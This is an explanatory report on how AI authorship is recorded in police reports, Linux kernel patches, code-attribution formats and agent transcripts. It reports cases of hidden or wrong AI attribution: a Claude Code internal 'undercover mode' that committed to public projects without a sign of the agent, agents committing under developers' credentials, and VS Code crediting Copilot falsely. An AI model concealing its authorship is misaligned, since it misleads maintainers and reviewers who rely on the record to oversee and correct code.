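Comparing the first draft with the final report is most useful for R2. Someone who read only the final report would assume that the officer heard a confession and wrote it down. The first draft lets the reader see that the software supplied the word "admitted" and the officer left it in. A defence lawyer could then ask the officer what the customer actually said.

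The lawyer needs the recording to find out whether R2 is true. Suppose the officer says, "You know you have to pay for that", and the customer answers, "Yeah". The customer may not be agreeing, since, as EFF has pointed out, people often say "yeah" only to show that they are listening. California's audit trail would identify the right recording, but this section of the law doesn't require the agency to keep that recording.

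The comparison can mislead a reader about R3. The officer had smelled alcohol and typed "drunk" in the notes at D3, and Draft One worked the word into a sentence. Because nobody on the recording mentions alcohol, the reader may conclude that the software invented the observation. The log shows that the officer supplied notes, but the software discarded their text. California defines a first draft as the work of AI alone, which fits badly here because the officer supplied notes before the software wrote the draft.

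R4 replaced a blank, so it looks like the officer's own sentence, but the software could have written it. Suppose the officer discarded the first draft and requested another, which turned the customer's words "let me past" into "tried to push past me", and the officer kept that sentence. The log should show two requests, so a careful reviewer would know that a second draft had existed. But if the department had saved only the first, nobody could check what the second contained. Axon's guide doesn't make clear which version is saved when an officer generates several before inserting one.

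The officer might instead have read that sentence in a discarded draft, typed it into the report, and written the rest by hand. Even a record of every keystroke would then credit the officer with the sentence. The record would correctly show who typed the words, but not where the claim came from.

R5 could be the work of a second editor. Perhaps a sergeant saw the receipt and corrected the price after the officer had pasted the text into Word. The comparison shows that the price changed, but not who changed it or why. The records system may log later edits made within it, but it would have no record of edits made in Word.

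The March 2025 version of the bill would have dealt with the second draft by requiring agencies to keep both drafts. It would have helped less with the sergeant's changes, because it made the drafting program responsible for recording changes, and Draft One cannot detect those made in another program. It would not have made the retyped sentence traceable either, since that would require a record that the officer had seen the software's version first.

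A comparison also does not reveal what both versions leave out. An Arvada police spokesperson told Kelley that if a suspect threatened to kill an officer's family, Draft One might write only that the person was upset about the arrest. If the officer did not add the threat, the two versions would match.

The program's name alone doesn't show which version drafted a report. California requires the report to identify "Draft One" but not its version, and Axon's list of logged events includes no model version or prompt. The program may also change under the same name. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* covers a feature that learns a department's preferred style from its past drafts and final reports, then applies it to new drafts. If drafts began using "admitted" more often in June, a reviewer would want to know whether the style rules had changed in May.

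### Utah and elsewhere

Utah was the first state to pass a law on AI-written police reports. According to EFF's summary, the law, SB 180, requires a disclaimer on any report that includes AI-generated text and requires the officer to certify that they checked the report for accuracy. EFF does not mention any requirement to keep the first draft. A Utah department could meet both requirements with Axon's draft storage switched off, and readers of its reports would know that AI was used but have no first draft to compare with the final version.

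Only Utah and California had passed such laws in 2025, by EFF's count that December, and EFF expected many more states to follow in 2026. Police departments in Michigan were among those considering or using Draft One in October 2026, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Where no state rule applies, each department decides whether to turn on draft storage, and a defendant may learn of that choice only after asking for a draft that no longer exists.

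## The Linux kernel's label for AI-assisted changes

Legislators in Utah and California made police departments disclose their use of AI. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind Android phones and most web servers, agreed on a similar disclosure among themselves and dropped it within a year. Their arguments on public mailing lists show who wanted the disclosure and what they hoped to do with it.

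### How a change enters the kernel

A developer proposes a change by emailing a *patch*, which contains a message explaining the reason for the change, followed by the lines to remove and add. Other developers comment on it. If the *maintainer* in charge of that part of the kernel accepts the patch, it becomes a *commit*, a permanent entry in the project's history. For each commit, Git, the program that stores this history, keeps the changed lines, the message and the names of the *author*, who wrote the change, and the *committer*, who added it to the history. When a change takes several patches, the developer introduces them in a separate email called a *cover letter*, which Git does not store.

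The message usually ends with *trailers*, lines that pair a fixed label with a value so that programs can search for them. The most important is "Signed-off-by". By adding it, a person certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's open-source licence. Each maintainer who passes the patch on adds another sign-off, so the sign-offs record its route. The table breaks down Christian Brauner's July 2026 patch, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, which concerns the AI label itself.

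| Part | Value | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Christian Brauner | Who submitted the change as their own |
| Signed-off-by | Christian Brauner | He certifies his right to submit it |
| Reviewed-by | Lorenzo Stoakes, Jeff Layton, Jori Koolstra | Three people read the patch and found it acceptable |
| Message-ID | An email's identifier | Where to find the patch in the mailing-list archive |
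| Signed-off-by | Jonathan Corbet | The maintainer who accepted the patch and passed it on |

Someone who found a mistake in this patch would know whom to ask and who had approved it, but would be less sure who or what wrote it. A person may sign off on code that somebody else wrote, if its licence allows this, and Git takes the author's name from the developer's email or settings. When an agent writes a patch, the author and sign-off lines normally both name the developer who sent it.

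### The label's short life

In June 2025, the kernel developer Sasha Levin told a conference about a kernel patch that a language model had generated. This surprised even the maintainer who had accepted the patch, according to *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025), an article on the news site LWN.

Developers then proposed several trailers for such patches. David Alan Gilbert suggested "Generated-by", which would also cover older tools such as Coccinelle, a program that makes the same edit throughout the code by following a rule a developer writes. Levin at first used "Co-developed-by", which normally names a human co-author. David Hildenbrand and Konstantin Ryabitsev preferred "Assisted-by", and Levin's revised proposal, *README*, had adopted it by August. A later draft's list of labels to avoid included "Assisted-by: AI", with the comment "Too vague". Kees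 Cook liked the draft's new sections but wanted to leave the labels out until developers had discussed them in person.

They did so in December 2025 at the Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of about 30 kernel developers. The attendees agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it.

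The resulting rule shipped with Linux 7.0. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* said that contributors who had used AI should name the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools, for example "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". They should not list compilers, editors or other basic tools. The document forbade AI agents to add "Signed-off-by", because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin.

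The project did little to publicise the rule. In March 2026 Bart Van Assche reported that checkpatch, the kernel's script for checking patches, gave a warning when contributors followed the documentation and used the new label. Later that month Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, noticed that the main guide to submitting patches did not mention the requirement, and proposed adding it.

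Brauner's July patch shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", where LLM stands for large language model. Brauner thought that naming specific models gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. The next day Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement in the patch *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026). Corbet hesitated to apply Brauner's patch without a consensus, but eventually did. The kernel documentation then recommended a label almost identical to the one described as too vague in the earlier draft.

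The shorter label lasted less than three months. On 8 October 2026, attendees at the next Maintainers Summit, in Prague, agreed to drop it. The next day Levin, who had written the original rule, posted a patch to remove it, which was still under discussion a week later. By November the kernel documentation no longer had a section on attribution or mentioned "Assisted-by".

### How many patches carried it

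Levin's case for removal rested on figures from Linux 7.3, which was then close to release. By release candidate 7, a late test version, developers had added 18,533 commits, not counting merges, which mostly just join two lines of history. About 10% had the label, though developers believed AI use was much wider, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that Corbet counted 1,884 labeled commits for LWN. At the summit, Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now used language models.

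These numbers are too crude to give a compliance rate. Airlie's guess was about people, and someone who uses a model for one patch may write the next without it. The 10% also counts only the labels that reached the history, which are fewer than contributors declared. One maintainer wrote in July that they had set up Git to delete the labels so that the history of the networking code would be "ads-free". If that went on during the 7.3 cycle, some patches lost their labels before anybody counted them. Still, even a generous correction would leave most AI-assisted commits unlabelled if AI use was anywhere near as common as the developers thought.

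### A signal for reviewers

Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, was the label's firmest defender in July. When Layton pointed out that many people ignored the requirement, Kroah-Hartman answered that the project should get them to follow it. Laurent Pinchart, another developer, used the information to decide how and when to review a patch. Kroah-Hartman did the same and did not care about statistics.

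This is a sensible use for the label when it is present. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote a patch can look harder for code that reads well but does the wrong thing. Kroah-Hartman reported that the label was already useful for many patches in his areas, which is better evidence than most people in the debate offered.

If 90% of the 18,533 commits involved AI, that would be about 16,680 commits. Only 1,884 have a label, so roughly 14,800 of the 16,649 unlabelled commits, or 89%, would be AI-assisted, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a missing label. If only 30% of commits involved AI, 22% of the unlabelled ones would be AI-assisted. A missing label would then be weak evidence of human work, and two thirds of the AI-assisted commits would still be undeclared.

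The people whose patches most need scrutiny are the least likely to label them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over it, argued in January 2026 that people who send "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made patches, would never label it, and that documentation is for good actors. A developer in the July debate complained that labelling a reasonable patch aroused suspicion for no good reason. Under the kernel's guidelines, according to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*, maintainers may ask for extra testing of a tool-assisted patch, give it a lower priority or reject it without detailed review. Contributors who disclosed their use of AI therefore risked much more than those who kept quiet.

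Maintainers could not correct the imbalance by enforcing the rule because, as one of them explained, a contributor can deny having used AI, and even obvious signs are not proof. The same developer thought this had probably already happened with patches to the memory-management code. Working out authorship from the text itself is a separate research problem, and a maintainer could hardly reject a colleague's work on a hunch.

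### Why Signed-off-by works and Assisted-by didn't

"Signed-off-by" is self-declared too. Nobody checks whether a contributor has the right to submit the code, and a dishonest one can easily add the line. Yet practically every kernel commit has it, because a missing line is easy to notice. The checking script reports an error and the maintainer sends the patch back.

A patch that lacks a required "Assisted-by" tag looks the same as one that never needed it, so no script can flag the omission. A contributor who leaves the tag out has made no false statement that anyone could later hold against them, and may not have heard of the rule.

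At the Prague summit Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel should have a "Not-assisted-by" label, and Arnd Bergmann said that this would help in deciding whom to spend time on. If every patch had to include one label or the other, a script could catch omissions, and anyone who wanted to hide their use of AI would have to make a false statement under their own name. Some people would, but the kernel project already relies on people being more reluctant to sign something false than to leave something out.

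Drug laboratories avoid the problem by having the system, not the analyst, write the audit trail. The kernel project has no equivalent because patches arrive by email from computers it does not control. A coding agent could add the label automatically, as some contributors' agents presumably did, but the contributor can delete it before sending the patch.

Torvalds told the summit that many people were embarrassed to admit using the tools. He worried that a compulsory label would put them off altogether. Corbet argued that the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it. By October, Kroah-Hartman had also come to favor removal, but Shuah Khan still found the label useful.

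### Finding every patch from one tool

Some developers wanted the label to help with investigations years later. In 2025 Cook, who had initially opposed putting tool information in the trailers, accepted that it would help if somebody ever needed to find every patch from one tool. Steve Rostedt thought it might reveal patterns in the bugs a tool introduced, and Pinchart was thinking of copyright problems.

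Cook's purpose requires a nearly complete list. If a model version turned out to misuse one of the kernel's locks, which stop two processors from changing the same data at once, a search for the model's name would find only the patches whose authors had declared it. Judging by the figures for Linux 7.3, that search could miss most of the patches written with that version. It would still be worth doing, as long as nobody took an empty result to mean that the code was safe. Rostedt's purpose is easier to meet because a sample can reveal a pattern. The sample would be skewed, though, because people who read the documentation and label their patches are probably also more careful about testing them.

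The copyright argument divided people in a similar way. The developer who complained of prejudice asked whether, after an adverse ruling, the project would really go through its history and revert the labelled commits. It probably would not revert all of them, but a project that had to replace some code would prefer a partial list to none. An October blog post, LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), raised a different legal worry, that a person registering copyright in a partly AI-generated work in the United States must disclose which parts the AI generated, and that nobody can identify those parts without labels. The old label would not have solved this problem either, because it marked the whole commit.

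Both Cook's purpose and Rostedt's depend on the model's name, which Brauner's patch removed. Maintainers took the advertising complaint seriously enough to edit their history over it. Jakub Kicinski had already made that complaint in 2025, adding that tool information matters only during review. Theodore Ts'o pointed out that some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public. A neutral code for each model, with a list kept elsewhere, might have solved both problems, because the history would show no brand names and a company could reveal what its code stood for after the release. But the codes would also have given contributors another way to make mistakes.

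Even a full label such as "Claude:claude-3-opus" omits the prompt and the harness version, so two patches with the same label could come from quite different set-ups. When Gilbert first proposed a trailer in 2025, Ryabitsev objected that naming the tool does not show what version, prompt or context the contributor used.

Layton's broader objection was that nobody had explained what the data was for. One message in the debate said that collecting data for nebulous purposes usually turns out badly. The documentation's stated aim, to "track the evolving role of AI in the development process", reads more like curiosity than a plan. By July the developers had named several purposes, but these required different information. A reviewer needs to know what the AI did when the patch arrives, but not afterwards. Someone looking for bugs introduced by a tool needs the model's name for as long as the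 code is in use. Shortening the label to "LLM" satisfied the people who disliked brand names, but it gave too little information for either purpose.

### What the AI did

Much of the July debate was about degrees of AI help. Brauner quoted sample labels ranging from "translate commit message", through generating test cases and cleaning up logic, to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Pinchart was willing to support such labels and thought most people in the discussion agreed that the most important thing to know was how a contributor had used AI.

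Ryabitsev's compact version listed the AI's tasks in brackets after the label, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", where "codegen" means writing the code. Ryabitsev found that an agent could easily learn to add these notes. The format left out the model's name.

A hypothetical commit shows what the different forms would record. An AI review tool detects that a driver can read past the end of a buffer. The developer writes a 12-line fix by hand, an agent writes 45 lines of tests, and the developer has a model translate the commit message from Portuguese. A year later, somebody finds a fault in the fix.

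| Form of the label | What the later reader would see |
|---|---|
| Linux 7.0 | "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus" |
| July 2026 | "Assisted-by: LLM" |
| Ryabitsev's | "Assisted-by: LLM [triage, tests]" |
| November 2026 | Nothing |

With either of the official labels, the reader would probably suspect the AI of writing the faulty lines. With Ryabitsev's form, the reader would more likely suspect the developer, which is correct. But if the developer had accepted the agent's suggestion for even one of the twelve lines, an honest label would have to include "codegen", and the agent would again look responsible for all twelve. Only a record of who wrote each line could distinguish these cases, because a trailer applies to the whole commit.

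Another weakness of grading the amount of AI help is that help varies in more than one way. One developer may design a change and have the agent type it, while another takes the design from the agent and types every line, and it isn't obvious which of them had more help. The last of Brauner's sample labels also mixes up how much the AI wrote with how well the human understood it, although a developer can fully understand generated code or submit their own without understanding it.

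Some cases did not fit the label. In March a developer described a commit whose code contained no AI output but whose message quoted concerns that an AI reviewer had raised. The developer wondered whether to label it, and whether the kernel should distinguish finding a problem from writing new code. Such cases were no longer unusual by August, when Torvalds was attributing many of the small fixes to AI review.

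Letting the agent write the note, as Ryabitsev suggested, would save effort, but the agent can describe only the work in its own context. An agent that wrote the tests has no access to what the developer did the day before with another model. The developer would still have to correct the note, so its accuracy would still depend on people's willingness to declare their use of AI.

Christoph Hellwig thought the attributions worth having were those for tools like Coccinelle, where developers paste the script into the commit message. A reader can rerun the script and check that it produces the same change. Pasting an agent's prompt would help a reader understand what the developer had asked for, but rerunning it might produce a different patch.

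### What remains in the record

The kernel's developers kept the part of the policy that identifies an answerable person. AI agents still may not sign off, and the human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that looks for bugs must never send anything itself. Torvalds defended this approach on 13 October, when Pinchart argued that the project still needed to set expectations about AI. Torvalds replied that developers should understand their code whatever tools they use, and suggested sarcastically that the kernel might as well forbid compilers. This is a strong argument against banning tools, but Pinchart was asking for disclosure, not a ban. Compilers also differ from agents in a way that matters to an investigator, because the kernel's history contains the source code that goes into a compiler but not the prompt that goes into an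 agent.

Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about. The summit agreed that contributors should put this in the cover letter and need not put it in the changelog, the message that Git keeps. The separate *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* remain in force. When a tool created a meaningful amount of a contribution, they ask contributors to be open about it in "cover letters and changelogs", which leaves more in the permanent record than the summit's approach does.

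A cover letter suits reviewers better than the label did. Layton argued in July that it would give everyone what they wanted, since it has room to explain how the developer used the model. In October, Torvalds posted ten patches to speed up cases where many processors read the same file. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that he said the AI assistant Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and that he had run the benchmarks himself. That description is far more informative than "Assisted-by: LLM". Reviewers later found a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order, and Torvalds handed the work to another developer, Kiryl Shutsemau.

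Suppose a version of those patches enters the kernel under Shutsemau's name and a fault turns up in 2029. An investigator will find the author, sign-offs, reviewers and dates in Git. To learn that an agent wrote the first version, the investigator would have to follow the message identifier, if the maintainer kept it, to an email in the archive, and from there to Torvalds's earlier series. This might take an afternoon for one commit, but checking every commit that touched a certain kind of lock would mean reading thousands of emails, with no standard wording for AI use and sometimes no mention of it. A single patch may have no cover letter, only a space for comments that Git discards when the maintainer applies the patch.

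The labels that developers added before October stay in the history, because removing a rule does not change old commits. They could easily mislead someone who later counts them, since the number will rise through 2026 and then fall, although in November Torvalds credited AI fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

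## Recording who wrote each line of code

Programmers usually trace a single line of code, which a trailer cannot do, by running `git blame`. This command prints a file with the commit that last changed each line, along with that commit's author and date. Git counts any alteration as a change, so someone who re-indents a file appears to be the author of every line whose indentation they changed.

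*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an extreme case in which language models wrote all the formal code for a computer-checkable proof and made all 2,778 commits. Git listed 2,314 of those commits under people's accounts, and 1,990 had no mark of an agent. In the project's early days, agents ran in developers' terminals and used the Git credentials they found there, so running `git blame` on those early files would show the names of people who had not written the code.

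*Agent or Human?* (2026) describes a dispute that Git's history could not settle. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a contribution as probably AI-generated, and the contributor admitted only to using autocompletion.

### The Agent Trace record

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, proposed a common format for recording which lines of code AI wrote. The specification, *Agent Trace* (2026), defines a *trace record*. In the invented record below, an agent wrote a function that converts boxes into parts, in lines 10 to 20 of a file.

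```json
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "7b0c2f64-91de-4a35-8c17-e25f3d9a6b08",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-03T09:15:00Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "3c9e51f07ab2d4486e1f90c5b7d82a6340fe17c9"
  },
  "tool": { "name": "example-editor", "version": "4.2" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "shipments.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "urn:example:session-0417",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example-lab/coder-3" },
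      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 10,
        "end_line": 20,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5d1c07ae"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The revision is a fixed version of the whole project, which Git identifies by a commit's 40-character code. The record lists the files under the revision and, under each file, the conversations that produced text in it. Each conversation can have a link, a contributor and one or more line ranges. The contributor's type is "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". A range's content hash is a short code calculated from its text, so different text will almost always have a different hash.

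To find the origin of a line, a reader runs `git blame` to get the commit that last changed it, finds the trace record for that commit and file, and looks for the range that contains the line.

Much of this is optional. The smallest valid record in the specification gives a time, a file, a line range and the type "ai", with no model and no revision. Without a revision, the line numbers don't refer to any particular version of the file. The format also has no standard field for a person's name, so a reader has to guess from the commit's author who wrote a range marked "human". There are no fields for the instructing person or the approver either, though a tool could put them in the free-form metadata.

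The specification is an early draft. Its examples give the version as "0.1.0", but its schema accepts only two numbers separated by a dot, so a strict checker would reject the examples.

### Capturing and storing the records

Tools usually capture these records with *hooks*, commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as after an agent edits a file. Classmethod's developer blog post *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* (2026) built one for Claude Code. After every use of the agent's file-writing tools, a script received the file's path and the session's identifier and appended a record to a log. The hook's input did not include the model's name, so the first version of the script hard-coded one and would have credited that model whichever one was running. A better script could look up the name in the session's transcript.

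Another problem is that a hook runs as soon as the agent edits the file, before anyone has made a commit. Cursor's sample code gets the current commit from Git, which, as Classmethod points out, is the one before the edit. Someone who starts from the new commit will find no record under it. If the agent then adds code higher up in the same file, the first record's line numbers are out of date before the new commit exists.

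Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, avoids both difficulties by waiting until the commit to compile its record. Each time an agent uses a tool, it takes a checkpoint and identifies what has changed since the previous one. It marks a change as AI-written if an agent reports it, and as human-written if a person makes it between agent runs. When the developer commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into one list of line ranges for that commit.

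Agents also write files without using their editing tools, for example by running a shell command. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging, and more than 45% of the agents' tool calls were shell commands. Many of those would only have read files or run Git, but a hook that runs only when the editing tools are used will miss any that wrote code. Cursor wants such code attributed to the agent and suggests comparing the files before and after the command. Git AI tracks files that agents create this way, but it may miss them if the agent is working outside the project's main folder.

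The specification doesn't define where to store the records. Cursor's sample code writes them to an ordinary file in the project folder, and Classmethod told Git to ignore that file, which leaves the records on one computer. Git AI uses *git notes*, short texts that Git attaches to a commit but stores separately, so adding one doesn't alter the commit. Developers can share the notes along with the code, while the conversations are stored elsewhere.

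As with kernel patches, these records come from computers that the developers control, so somebody could alter them. agentdiff, another open-source tool, lets each developer sign their records with a cryptographic key. Signing would reveal later changes to a record, but not edits that the hook missed.

### Eleven lines and four commits

Suppose the record above is correct when the developer makes the first commit. A person then inserts two lines directly above the function, and a formatting tool re-wraps the function's long lines, turning eleven lines into fourteen. The developer then *squashes* the three commits, or combines them into one.

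| Step | Where the agent's code is | What the range 10–20 now covers | Does the hash match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent writes the function | 10–20 | All of the agent's code | Yes |
| Person inserts two lines | 12–22 | The person's two lines and the agent's first nine | Yes, at 12–22 |
| Formatter re-wraps the function | 12–25 | The person's two lines and nine of the agent's fourteen | No |
| Developer squashes the commits | 12–25 | The same, but the record's commit has left the branch | No |

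After the insertion, a reader who relied only on the line numbers would credit the agent with two lines that a person wrote and miss the last two lines the agent wrote. Cursor's lookup avoids the first error because `git blame` attributes the inserted lines to the second commit. But the reader has to find the range containing "line N", and the specification doesn't make clear whether N is the line's current number or its number in the recorded commit. The last line of the function was line 20 when the agent wrote it and is now line 22, which is outside the range. `git blame` can print the old number, and a reader who uses it will attribute all eleven lines correctly.

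The hash works here too, because software can hash each run of eleven lines in the file until it finds the match at lines 12–22. If the person had put the two lines in the middle of the function, no run of eleven lines would have matched.

After the formatter runs, the hash no longer matches because the text has changed, even though the program does the same thing. The specification doesn't define whether to ignore spaces and line breaks, and ignoring them wouldn't help if the formatter also added a comma. For the re-wrapped lines, `git blame` now points to the formatting commit, which has no trace record. A developer who knows that this commit changed only the layout can tell `git blame` to skip it, and `git blame` will then usually point to the agent's commit.

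Squashing removes that route as well. `git blame` now gives the new commit for the whole passage, including the person's two lines, and nobody has written a trace record for that commit. The old record points to a commit that is no longer part of the branch and may eventually be deleted by Git. If the formatter had not run, a search by hash could have matched the record to the code, because that search doesn't depend on the commit. A reader can still learn that an agent wrote eleven lines of `shipments.py` on 3 November, but has no reliable way to find them.

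Some tools make records less dependent on Git's identifiers. Jujutsu, an alternative to Git, gives each change an identifier that survives most rewriting of the history, though Classmethod notes that squashing one change into another still leaves the first one's records attached to a change that no longer exists. agentdiff gives each record its own permanent identifier, so the record survives a squash, but its line ranges are of little use unless something updates them too.

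After a squash, Git AI merges the attributions from the old commits into a note on the new one, and according to its documentation, formatting does not turn AI lines into human ones. It should therefore handle all four steps if the squash happens on a computer with Git AI installed. Many teams squash on a site such as GitHub instead, where they need either the paid version of Git AI or an extra automated step. Git AI also loses track of a file that a developer renames with Git's own command. As recently as June, its changelog listed a fix to keep notes on the right commits after a squash (Git AI, 2026). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that attribution which disappears in an ordinary merge leaves "a confident but incomplete history".

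### What counts as "mixed"

Cursor defines "mixed" as "Human-edited AI output or AI-edited human code", with no minimum amount of editing. Taken literally, this definition makes an agent's line mixed if a person corrects a comma in it.

Other tools have no such category. Git AI labels every added line as human, AI or unknown, according to its *CLI Reference*. In the reference's sample output, an agent changes a person's `x = 1` to `x = 2`, and Git AI attributes the whole line to the agent. *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that continues to attribute a line to the agent unless a person has changed the code substantially. The table applies the three approaches to four awkward cases.

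| Case | Agent Trace | Git AI | Tracybot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person changes one character in an agent's line | Mixed | Human | Depends on how much text it compares |
| A person renames a variable throughout an agent's function | Mixed | Human, for the changed lines | Meant to stay with the agent |
| An agent writes out a person's detailed design | AI | AI | Agent, with the earlier prompts attached |
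| A person pastes in code from a chatbot's web page | AI, if the tool can tell | Human | Human |

Suppose the agent's function contains the line `parts = boxes * 10` and a person accidentally deletes the zero. The report is again wrong by a factor of ten, this time because of the person's edit. Git AI would label the line as human, which correctly directs a reviewer to that edit. A "mixed" label would at least show that a person and an AI had both worked on the line.

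When an agent's text is edited, Tracybot still attributes it to the agent if the similarity score between the old and new text is above 0.75. The score is BLEU, which researchers devised for judging machine translation, and it compares the texts by their runs of one, two, three and four *tokens* (words or symbols). For texts of equal length, the score is the fourth root of p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, where pₙ is the share of runs of n tokens in the new text that also occur in the old one.

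The damaged line has five tokens, and only the last has changed. The shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four tokens are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which gives a score of 0.67, so the tool attributes the line to the person. But if the tool compares a whole block of 60 tokens, the shares are 59/60, 57/59, 55/58 and 53/57. The score is 0.96, and the tool attributes the person's mistake to the agent.

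Renaming a variable can have the opposite effect, because the score measures how much text has changed, which is a poor guide to whether the change matters. If the variable's name appears eight times in the 60 tokens, well spread out, the shares fall to 52/60, 43/59, 34/58 and 25/57, and the score falls to 0.63. Tracybot would treat this as a major human rewrite, although the function works as before and the designers gave renaming as an example of a small edit.

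Albu and colleagues showed five attribution scenarios to 24 people, most of them early in their careers. In four of the five, more than 83% agreed with Tracybot. The participants judged screenshots and did not use the tool, so this is evidence that its threshold looks reasonable but not that it finds the source of errors. Participants also found a choice between human and agent too simple for code that both had worked on, and asked for a layered view.

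Cursor's definition of "ai" concerns only who generated the text, so a person's design that an agent writes out is labeled "ai". The label is correct under that definition, but a fault in the design would look like the agent's. Here the linked prompts matter more than the label. The last prompt before an edit may be only "go ahead", so Tracybot also stores the planning prompts that came before it. For Claude Code and Codex, it stores up to five earlier prompts that changed no files. A design that the person explained six prompts earlier, or drew on a whiteboard, would be missing.

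Pasted text is harder to attribute because no hook runs when a person copies code from a browser. Git AI credits a person with whatever they add between agent runs, and Tracybot treats every line it cannot trace to an agent as human. Labeling such code "unknown" would be more accurate in both cases. Conversely, when an agent moves a colleague's old function into a new file, a hook may record the whole function as newly written by AI.

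A short history of each line would be more useful than the label "mixed", because it would show that an agent wrote the line and a person later deleted a zero. Tracybot keeps the earlier agent conversations for a line, but its view leaves out the person's edits. Probably only a minority of code needs such a history. Baumann and colleagues found that agents and people both contributed committed lines in 33.9% of sessions, but people directly overwrote only about 3% of the code that agents produced. They deleted about 30% of it, but deleted lines need no label.

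### What the specification leaves out

Cursor excludes legal ownership and copyright, the quality of the code, and the training data behind a model's output. Marking a range "ai" therefore does not answer any of the copyright questions that worried kernel developers, though it would narrow them from a whole commit to particular lines. Leaving out quality is sensible, since a record made as the code is written cannot include the result of a later review. Because training data is excluded, if a model reproduced someone else's code, the record would identify the model but not the original.

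One developer, in a note also called *Agent Trace* (2026), objected that the specification did not define where or how anyone would use the records. The specification also does not define where to store them, so two tools can both follow it and still be unable to find each other's records if one uses a database and the other a file.

### Adoption and rival tools

In April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reported early support for Agent Trace from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode, and recommended that teams assess it. It also listed Git AI as an implementation, although Git AI's documentation describes a different format. The agent VT Code and agentdiff write Agent Trace records. In June, Classmethod found no standard tool for reading them. In late November the specification was still a request for comments at version 0.1.0.

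Attribution tools differ mainly in what they link a line of code to. According to an October 2026 comparison by Albu and colleagues, Git AI and Cursor Blame link it to a whole agent session, which may cover several unrelated tasks. PromptTrace links it to a single prompt. Entire, the logging tool behind the SWE-chat data, keeps session transcripts on a separate branch of the project, and its users have made more than 700 public projects available for study.

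According to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026 to help show what its agent Codex is worth to customers. Git AI still tracks other companies' agents, but OpenAI now owns this tool, which measures how much code Codex and its competitors contribute. The proposed neutral format comes from Cursor, which also sells agents. Companies that use such figures to choose a supplier would benefit from checking a sample by hand.

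### Labels that ignored who wrote the code

In March 2026, Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, gained a setting that adds a trailer naming Copilot, the company's AI assistant, as co-author of a commit. The setting was initially off, but a change on 16 April turned it on for everyone, and the editor began crediting Copilot on commits it had not helped with, according to Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*. Some of the affected developers had switched Copilot off altogether. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that Microsoft reversed the change after developers complained.

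A false label of this kind is hard to disprove because the trailer doesn't point to any line or conversation. A trace record with line ranges and a link to a session would be easier to challenge, since a developer could show that the session did not exist.

By contrast, leaked source code for Anthropic's Claude Code revealed an "undercover mode" that let the agent commit to public projects without leaving any sign of itself, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The mode existed only in the company's internal version, and it dropped the usual co-author trailer, as Finisky's *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* describes. The security company Trend Micro says the mode was meant to keep internal information, such as model code names, out of employees' public contributions. Theodore Ts'o had raised a similar concern about unreleased models in the kernel debate. The concern is legitimate, but addressing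 it doesn't require hiding the AI. Agent Trace makes the model identifier optional, so Anthropic's staff could have marked the lines "ai" without naming the model.

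## Inside the transcript of an agent and its subagents

The link in a trace record leads to a *transcript*, the log that a harness keeps of one session with an agent. Someone who doubts a line of code can open the transcript to read the request, the agent's replies and the output of each tool. Claude Code's format is a good example because both Anthropic and independent developers have described it. Claude Code saves transcripts as plain text files on the user's computer, with one entry per line.

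### One entry, field by field

Suppose the analyst in the shipment example had used Claude Code. The harness would have logged E3, in which the query tool returned 1,240, roughly like this (real identifiers are much longer):

```json
{
  "type": "user",
  "uuid": "b-0002",
  "parentUuid": "a-0001",
  "isSidechain": true,
  "agentId": "9f31",
  "timestamp": "2026-06-02T09:14:07.512Z",
  "message": {
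    "role": "user",
    "content": [{
      "type": "tool_result",
      "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
      "content": "1240"
    }]
  }
}
```

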